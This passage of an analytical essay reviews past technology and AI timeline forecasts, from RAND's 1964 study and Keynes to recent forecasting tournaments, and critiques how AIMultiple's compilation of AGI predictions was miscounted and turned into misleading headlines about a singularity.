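| A direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but don't make them more intelligent |
| International agreements guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | No such agreements exist |

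In every row, events were slower than the panel expected. The first row is the most debatable, because workers who lose their jobs to automation may find other ones. The panel also misjudged which tasks were hard. It expected the IQ machine no later than newspapers sent electronically and printed at home, but people could already read and print newspapers from the internet in the 1990s.

Forecasts on other subjects were often more accurate. The space panel expected a global communication satellite system in 1968, and one was working by 1969. In RAND's short retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among the successes. The population panel did badly. It forecast about 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

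Bauman also says that one panelist predicted people would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Attributing gravity control to one panelist understates how widely the science panel expected it, since the panel's median date was no later than 2100. The idea of lifting troops came from Gordon and Helmer, who were imagining military uses for the panel's inventions.

Gordon and Helmer found a rough rule for how much the experts disagreed. If the median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, the rule gives a range of 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer warned readers not to put too much trust in any of the dates.

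The experts seem to have been overconfident about machine intelligence even after allowing for this spread. For events they expected by 2000, they typically put the year by which they felt 90% sure 1.8 times as far away as the year for 50%. If the IQ machine followed that pattern, they were wrongly 90% sure of having it by about 2011.

### An early forecast of abundance

The RAND study is also an early example of experts foreseeing abundance. Gordon and Helmer report a consensus that there would eventually be plenty of energy, food and raw materials. They drew part of this consensus from the science panel, which expected factories to make protein economically and farmers to cultivate the oceans on a large scale.

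But they doubted that everyone would get a share. The automation panel thought that an effective worldwide distribution system might not exist until later in the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer warned that hunger could continue "in the face of plenty" and that the shortages could lead to wars. They also feared that robots would leave many people without suitable work in "an economy of potential abundance". They wrote that earning a living might then become a privilege, and that people might have to invent leisure activities to give their lives meaning.

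The warning about food has held up better than most of the predicted dates for automation. The world now grows enough to feed everybody, yet the United Nations estimated that more than 600 million people went hungry in 2024. The median expert had given a 50% chance that a guaranteed economic minimum would exist by that year. Bauman notes that a few countries have experimented with basic incomes, but these national trials fall far short of a worldwide guarantee.

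The automation panel also considered ways to deal with unemployment, and rated one of them, a law to shorten the working week by 20%, moderately to highly likely. In the United States, where most of the panel's members presumably lived, the standard week was 40 hours in 1964 and still is.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes had expected a much larger cut in working hours. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would then be enough, and that people would work even that much mainly out of habit.

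In 1930, Keynes forecast four- to eightfold growth over a century, which requires about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. This was a bold forecast at the start of the Depression, and it was broadly right. Output per person is now more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and more than five times in the United States. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no large rise in population, but growth reached his range despite both.

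The average working week in both countries is still more than twice as long as he expected. In his defence, people now spend a smaller part of their lives at work, because they study for longer, take paid holidays and live for many years after they retire. Someone content with an ordinary 1930 standard of living might also be able to earn it in far fewer hours, if an employer offered such short hours and rent had not risen.

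Most people used the higher output to buy more things instead. Keynes had foreseen part of the reason. He thought that the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have could soon be met, but he admitted that the desire to be ahead of their neighbours might be impossible to satisfy. In rich countries, the first kind of need is arguably close to being met for food and clothing, but much less so for housing and care.

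His essay is probably the best single test of the popular claim about abundance, because he forecast both output and the life that would follow from it. He was right about growth, which would have been a good reason to trust him on leisure, but he was wrong about leisure. Other futurists should therefore expect their forecasts of abundance to be checked separately on output and on how people live.

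### Always about twenty years away

Keynes and the RAND experts are only a few cases. To look for a pattern across many more, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compiled every AI prediction they could find. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for AI. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions closely resembled earlier ones that had failed.

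Forecasts that keep putting AI the same number of years away are suspicious, because the wait should get shorter as time passes. If people in 1970 say that AI is twenty years away, and people in 1990 say the same, they can't both be right. The second group might have learned something that justified the delay. But if every generation gives the same number, it probably depends more on how people make forecasts than on the state of the technology.

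Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* includes a cynical explanation that forecasters choose dates near enough to win credit but far enough away that they will have retired before the predictions fail. A reader replied that forecasters don't need to wait until retirement because people rarely check predictions.

Another explanation is the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which holds that people predict the technology that will save them will arrive shortly before they expect to die. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 should then predict AI in a little under 40 years. Armstrong and Sotala compared the forecasts with the forecasters' life expectancies and did not find this pattern. Hope may still influence forecasts, since a person can be hopeful without timing the event to her own death. But the result counts against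 dismissing Kurzweil's dates, or anyone else's, just because the forecaster might live to see them.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a mistake in how they built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The study therefore can't show that AI researchers know no more than other people about when AI will come. The correction doesn't show that they know more, either, and the contradictions among the experts are still a problem.

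The dataset was also necessarily incomplete, as Armstrong acknowledged in *AI timeline predictions*. For surveys, he entered only the median expert's answer, so one person's guess in a magazine could count as much as a poll of dozens. A reader objected that this threw away useful data. He thought he remembered a 1970s survey in which people gave timelines of more than 50 years, although Armstrong had written that nobody did so before 1990.

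In Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, the most common estimate for when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence was "more than 50 years", according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers his sample more representative than those of other surveys and says that his respondents did pretty well. When the fifty years ended in 2022, no one yet had a strong case that machines had reached that level.

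The contrast suggests that public predictions are a biased sample of what researchers believe. Someone who expects human-level machines in 2030 has more reason to write about them than someone who doesn't expect them for fifty years. This would make the field look more optimistic about dates than it is, and may also explain part of the clustering that Armstrong and Sotala found.

In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, a participant who appears to be Armstrong said that the forecasters rarely cited each other. He thought many of the predictions looked like individual guesses, and he had seen no sign of an expert consensus.

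Poor forecasts of AI shouldn't be surprising. MIRI, drawing on Armstrong and Sotala, notes that experts tend to do badly when they get no feedback and the thing they are judging keeps changing. People predicting the first human-level AI can't practise on repeated forecasts and learn from the results, as weather forecasters do every day.

Other long-term forecasts have done somewhat better. Mullins scored 423 of them in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* and found that every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess, although analysing trends worked better than asking experts. This gives some support to Kurzweil, who relies heavily on trends, and less to surveys of experts. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, and those about the economy were the least accurate.

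### When AI moved faster than expected

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the expert panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated their forecasts in teams and tried to change each other's minds. Most of the questions were about distant catastrophes, but some had answers by 2025.

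Three of these questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests by mid-2025. For competition mathematics problems, the experts had given an average probability of about 21% to the result AI achieved, and the superforecasters about 9%. The figures were 25% and 7% for a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and about 44% and 20% for a test of reading long passages. The experts had also given AI a 9% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

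The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on questions about AI, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The superforecasters' good record on elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to a technology changing this quickly. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show whether the optimists or the pessimists about humanity's survival are right.

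The Olympiad result may make forecasters look more cautious than they were, because a forecast that puts an event too late can be proved wrong at any time, while one that puts it too early can be proved wrong only after its date has passed. Suppose that in 2022 one person predicted a breakthrough for 2035 and another predicted a different breakthrough for 2030. If only the first breakthrough has happened, the first forecast already looks too cautious, while the second can still look reasonable. Cautious forecasts will therefore be overrepresented among those that have failed so far. The test scores don't have this problem because everyone was forecasting for the same fixed date, and they were also higher than most people expected.

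The institute's newer panel has made similar errors. Its median forecast for the best AI score on a hard coding benchmark was 14%, but the score reached 33%.

The panel also forecast how long a task AI would be able to handle by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. The panel's median forecast was 3 hours 24 minutes. By May the best system had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

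Because the forecast is about the best system so far, the figure can't fall unless METR revises its measurements. If the horizon doubled just once between May and December, it would end the year at more than six hours. The panel's forecast could still be close, but only if progress slowed sharply.

### From capability to welfare

The panel's forecasts of 5% growth and a life expectancy of 95 already assumed the rapid scenario. Faster AI progress than the experts expected makes that scenario more likely, but it doesn't show that they underestimated how much health and wealth would improve if it happened.

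The tournament gives one reason to keep the two questions apart. Its participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve but overestimated progress in climate technologies. In 2024, clean hydrogen cost more than they had forecast, and companies were removing much less carbon dioxide from the air than expected. A program can improve as soon as a company releases a new version, while cheaper fuel also needs factories, pipelines and customers. Abundance would require a lot of such infrastructure, although AI might eventually help people build it faster.

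Human choices are another source of error. The novelist Isaac Asimov also published predictions in 1964, for the world fifty years later. Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* concludes that technology had been fairly easy to foresee but human nature had not.

There is hardly any record of whether experts can predict welfare after a rapid advance in AI, because the first of the panel's scenarios can't be checked until 2030. The nearest comparison is Keynes's 1930 prediction that advanced countries would become rich enough within a century for people to work about fifteen hours a week. Those countries became as rich as he predicted, but most people there still work five days a week.

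## How compilations and headlines produce a consensus

Most people who read that experts expect a singularity read it in a news article and have never seen a questionnaire. The article's writer may have relied on a compilation that pools the results of many surveys. Several such articles since early 2025 have used a compilation by AIMultiple, a commercial research site. The site sells premium access to its data and offers to use AI agents to automate a business process for visitors.

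### What AIMultiple pooled

Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at AIMultiple, describes the February 2026 version of his *AGI/Singularity* as an analysis of 9,800 predictions. He drew on eight surveys. Besides the AI Impacts, Müller and Bostrom, and AGI-09 surveys, he used two surveys of AI experts, by Baobao Zhang and Ross Gruetzemacher, and a set of interviews by Emerj, a company that studies business uses of AI. He added forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions; the prediction market Manifold; and Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record. He also included predictions by 15 entrepreneurs and researchers.

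The table lists the numbers and dates he gives. For most of the surveys, the date is the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance.

| Source | Number counted | What people forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | The same | 2060 |
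| Müller and Bostrom | 550 | Machines can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Zhang | 296 | Machines beat the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher | 165 | Machines can do 99% of paid tasks as well as an average person | 2068 |
| Emerj | 32 | The singularity | 45% said before 2060 |
| AGI-09 | 21 | Several milestones, up to superhuman AI | About 2050 |
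| Metaculus, four questions | 3,759 | A Turing test, "weakly general" AI, general AI and others | 2028–2035 |
| Manifold | 1,100 | A difficult Turing test | 2035 |
| Samotsvety | 8 | AGI | 2041 |
| Individuals | 15 | Various | 2026–2050 |

The numbers add up to 9,814, so Dilmegani seems to have reached his total by adding them. The 2023 AI Impacts survey accounts for 28% of the total, and Metaculus and Manifold together account for about half. Anyone can enter a forecast on those two platforms, so the "9,800 predictions" did not necessarily all come from experts.

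AIMultiple's chart plots a separate average for each type of source in each year, which sensibly keeps researchers apart from platform users, so no result on the page is based on all 9,800 predictions. A reader who sees that number above a claim about AI researchers will probably think the claim has much more evidence behind it than it does.

### Errors in the count

The figure of 550 people credited to Müller and Bostrom's survey is the number they invited, 549, rounded up. Only 170 replied. The other 379 presumably include Hubert Dreyfus, who had refused to take part.

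This mistake probably came from Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, which also describes 550 participants. Emerj paraphrased one of the survey's questions as "When is AGI likely to happen?" and said it was paraphrasing. AIMultiple presents the same words as the question the participants answered, although Müller and Bostrom had avoided the term "AGI".

The Metaculus figure counts forecasts as if they were people. Dilmegani added up the number of people who answered each of four questions, the two largest counts being 1,800 and 1,700. Someone who answered all four was counted four times, so the 3,759 forecasts could have come from as few as 1,800 people. Using that figure and Müller and Bostrom's actual number of replies, the total would fall from 9,814 to about 7,500. It would fall further if some researchers answered more than one AI Impacts survey, which is likely because all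 three waves drew on researchers who had published at the same two conferences.

The dates can also be misleading. The May 2025 version of Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* lists two Metaculus forecasts, for 2026 and 2030, as answers from 2020. The questions apparently opened that year, but users can change their forecasts at any time. A reader could easily conclude that forecasters in 2020 already expected AGI within ten years.

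By February 2026 those two forecasts had moved to 2028 and 2033. Forecasters on the largest platform had moved their dates two or three years later in nine months, while AIMultiple still said that respondents expected the singularity earlier than before. That was true of AI researchers between 2022 and 2023, but not of these forecasters in 2025.

### One word for many milestones

AIMultiple treats AGI and the singularity as the same event, describing the singularity in its May 2025 version as "also called Artificial General Intelligence". Someone who predicts that a program will pass a Turing test in 2029 therefore appears in its singularity timeline, even if they expect nothing dramatic to follow.

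Merging the milestones also makes it hard to say why the dates differ. Manifold's users gave 2035 for a machine that can pass for human in conversation, while Gruetzemacher's experts gave 2068 for a machine that can do 99% of paid work. The two groups might still agree about how fast AI will improve.

AIMultiple also claims that AGI is "inevitable according to most AI experts". None of the surveys, as it describes them, supports this. A 50% chance of AGI by 2047 leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later or never, and a fifth of Emerj's respondents thought the singularity would probably never happen. AIMultiple supports the claim with its own argument that human intelligence is fixed while machine intelligence keeps growing, so machines must overtake people unless they reach a hard limit. That argument may be right, but it is not evidence of what most experts believe.

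The May 2025 version groups a survey that did not ask for a date with surveys in which researchers estimated one. In that survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

AIMultiple's compilation also reports only the forecast dates from the surveys by AI Impacts and by Müller and Bostrom, leaving out what they found about good and bad outcomes. Its total therefore contains no evidence about abundance.

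### From the compilation to the headline

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' averaged forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. In May 2025 AIMultiple reported that such intelligence "is estimated to occur until 2040". That year matches the answers to one of the survey's two wordings, but AIMultiple does not mention a choice between them. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which covered the compilation's February 2025 update, went further and reported that the survey suggested AGI would be achieved "by 2040 at the latest", a deadline seven years before the date by which the researchers had given it a 50% chance.

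Live Science also said that scientists generally expect AGI before 2040, but later in the same article it gives the compilation's range for a 50% chance as 2040 to 2061. It repeats the claim that AGI is a matter of "when, not if", and presents AIMultiple's own arguments as the reasons scientists are certain of it.

The year 2026 in the Live Science headline comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his 2024 statement that powerful AI could be one or two years away but "could also be considerably further out". AIMultiple shortened this to the claim that he "expects singularity by 2026", which turned a possibility into an expectation, replaced powerful AI with the singularity, and dropped the second half of his sentence. Live Science did keep the word "could".

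Later in 2025, Popular Mechanics covered the compilation under a headline saying that scientists were suggesting humanity might reach the singularity within six months. By October the headline said three months, or around the start of 2026. None of the surveys in the compilation has a 50% date near that year. In the May 2025 version, 2026 appears only as the date for Amodei, Elon Musk, and Metaculus's "weakly general" AI. The "scientists" in the headline were therefore probably two heads of AI companies. AIMultiple warns that this group is more optimistic because it benefits from interest in AI.

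In November 2026, a popular online encyclopedia's entry on the singularity cited the magazine article for two findings in a row. It said that a review of 15 years of surveys had found most experts expecting AGI by 2100, and that "a more recent analysis" by AIMultiple put AGI around 2040. Both descriptions fit the same compilation, so readers see one source as two that roughly agree. The entry also included a caution missing from the headlines, that AGI is a level well below the singularity.

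Live Science was more careful in 2026. Its *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports only that some people see a roughly 50% chance of human-level AGI within a few decades. It attributes this to "a 2025 study" of over 8,000 predictions, which appears to be the AIMultiple page. Readers would probably not guess from the word "study" that this is a company's web page, which the company can rewrite at any time.

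AIMultiple has rewritten its summary. By November 9, 2026, Dilmegani had raised the total to 10,000 predictions and corrected the AI Impacts date to 2047, but the encyclopedia was still quoting the old summary later that month. He had also changed the main answer. In February the page gave separate dates for researchers (the 2040s), forecasting communities (around the 2030s) and entrepreneurs (within a few years). In November it gave one answer, "between late 2020s and early 2030s", although its text still put the 50% date in most surveys between 2047 and 2061. The new answer evidently follows the forecasting communities and the entrepreneurs, but readers can't tell that from the answer itself.

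### Emerj's interviews

Emerj's interviews are one of the smallest sources in the compilation and the only one in which researchers forecast a singularity by name. Emerj interviewed 32 people with doctorates, "almost all" of them in AI, according to its *How We Will Reach the Singularity*. One was James Hughes, the sociologist who had surveyed transhumanists for the IEET. Emerj defined the singularity as a future event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "with profound consequences for society".

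Emerj set out to answer six questions:

- When will the singularity occur, if it does?
- How are people most likely to achieve an intelligence beyond the human?
- Will AI split into many systems or merge into one?
- What role will humans play afterwards?
- Should international bodies such as the United Nations guide AI?
- What should businesses and governments do now?

Of the respondents, 45% expected the singularity before 2060, 34% expected it later, and 21% thought it would probably never occur. Overall, 62% expected it before 2100. The percentages fit 29 answers better than 32, so three people may not have answered this question. If so, 13 people expected a singularity before 2060, 10 expected one later, and 6 expected none.

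Emerj called its article a "timeline consensus" but acknowledged much disagreement, including over whether the singularity would happen at all. Of the 29 respondents, 24% chose 2036 to 2060, the most popular answer, and 21% chose "likely never", a difference of one person. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 62% who expected a singularity this century would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Emerj warned that its respondents might not be typical, because people who expect a singularity may have been more willing to talk about it.

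None of the six questions is directly about whether the result would be good. The closest is the one about humans' role, which Emerj covers in *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* An answer to it would not show whether the result was good, since people might have little influence and live very comfortably, or remain in charge of a poor and dangerous world. The interviews provide weak evidence that AI researchers expect a singularity this century and no evidence that they expect abundance.

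Emerj also made mistakes when it compared its results with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent was 90% confident that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2075. Emerj reported that half of the respondents saw a 90% chance of its arriving *after* 2075, which nearly reverses the meaning. Someone who is 90% sure that such machines will arrive by 2080, for example, sees only a 10% chance that they will arrive later. Emerj then concluded that its own respondents expected the singularity sooner than Müller and Bostrom's did.

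It also replaced the term "high-level machine intelligence" with "AGI" when discussing Müller and Bostrom and with "the singularity" when discussing AI Impacts. It then called it strange that AI Impacts had asked whether, two years later, machines would be "vastly" better than people. The question is strange only because of the substitution. AI Impacts was asking what would follow human-level machines and had not assumed that their arrival was the singularity.

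### Testing a claim that experts agree

A reader can check any sentence of the form "experts agree" by looking for the answers to five questions:

- Whom did the researchers ask?
- How many of those people answered?
- What were the exact words of the question?
- What did respondents have to assume?
- How far apart were their answers?

Thinkers360, a network of business commentators, reported a "clear consensus" that the singularity would come this century. It had surveyed a panel of its own "top thought leaders", and the majority seems to have been eight people. Panelists were asked whether they agreed that AI will surpass human intelligence *and* drive "exponential, unpredictable change", so someone who accepted only the first half had no clear way to answer. The statement did not presuppose a singularity, but it allowed any date up to the end of the century. Panelists chose from five options,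 ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and could not give a probability, so someone who thought the singularity slightly more likely than not could have counted towards the consensus.

The claim "by 2040 at the latest" began as an AI Impacts survey result. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 18,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continued without major disruption, but individual forecasts varied widely.
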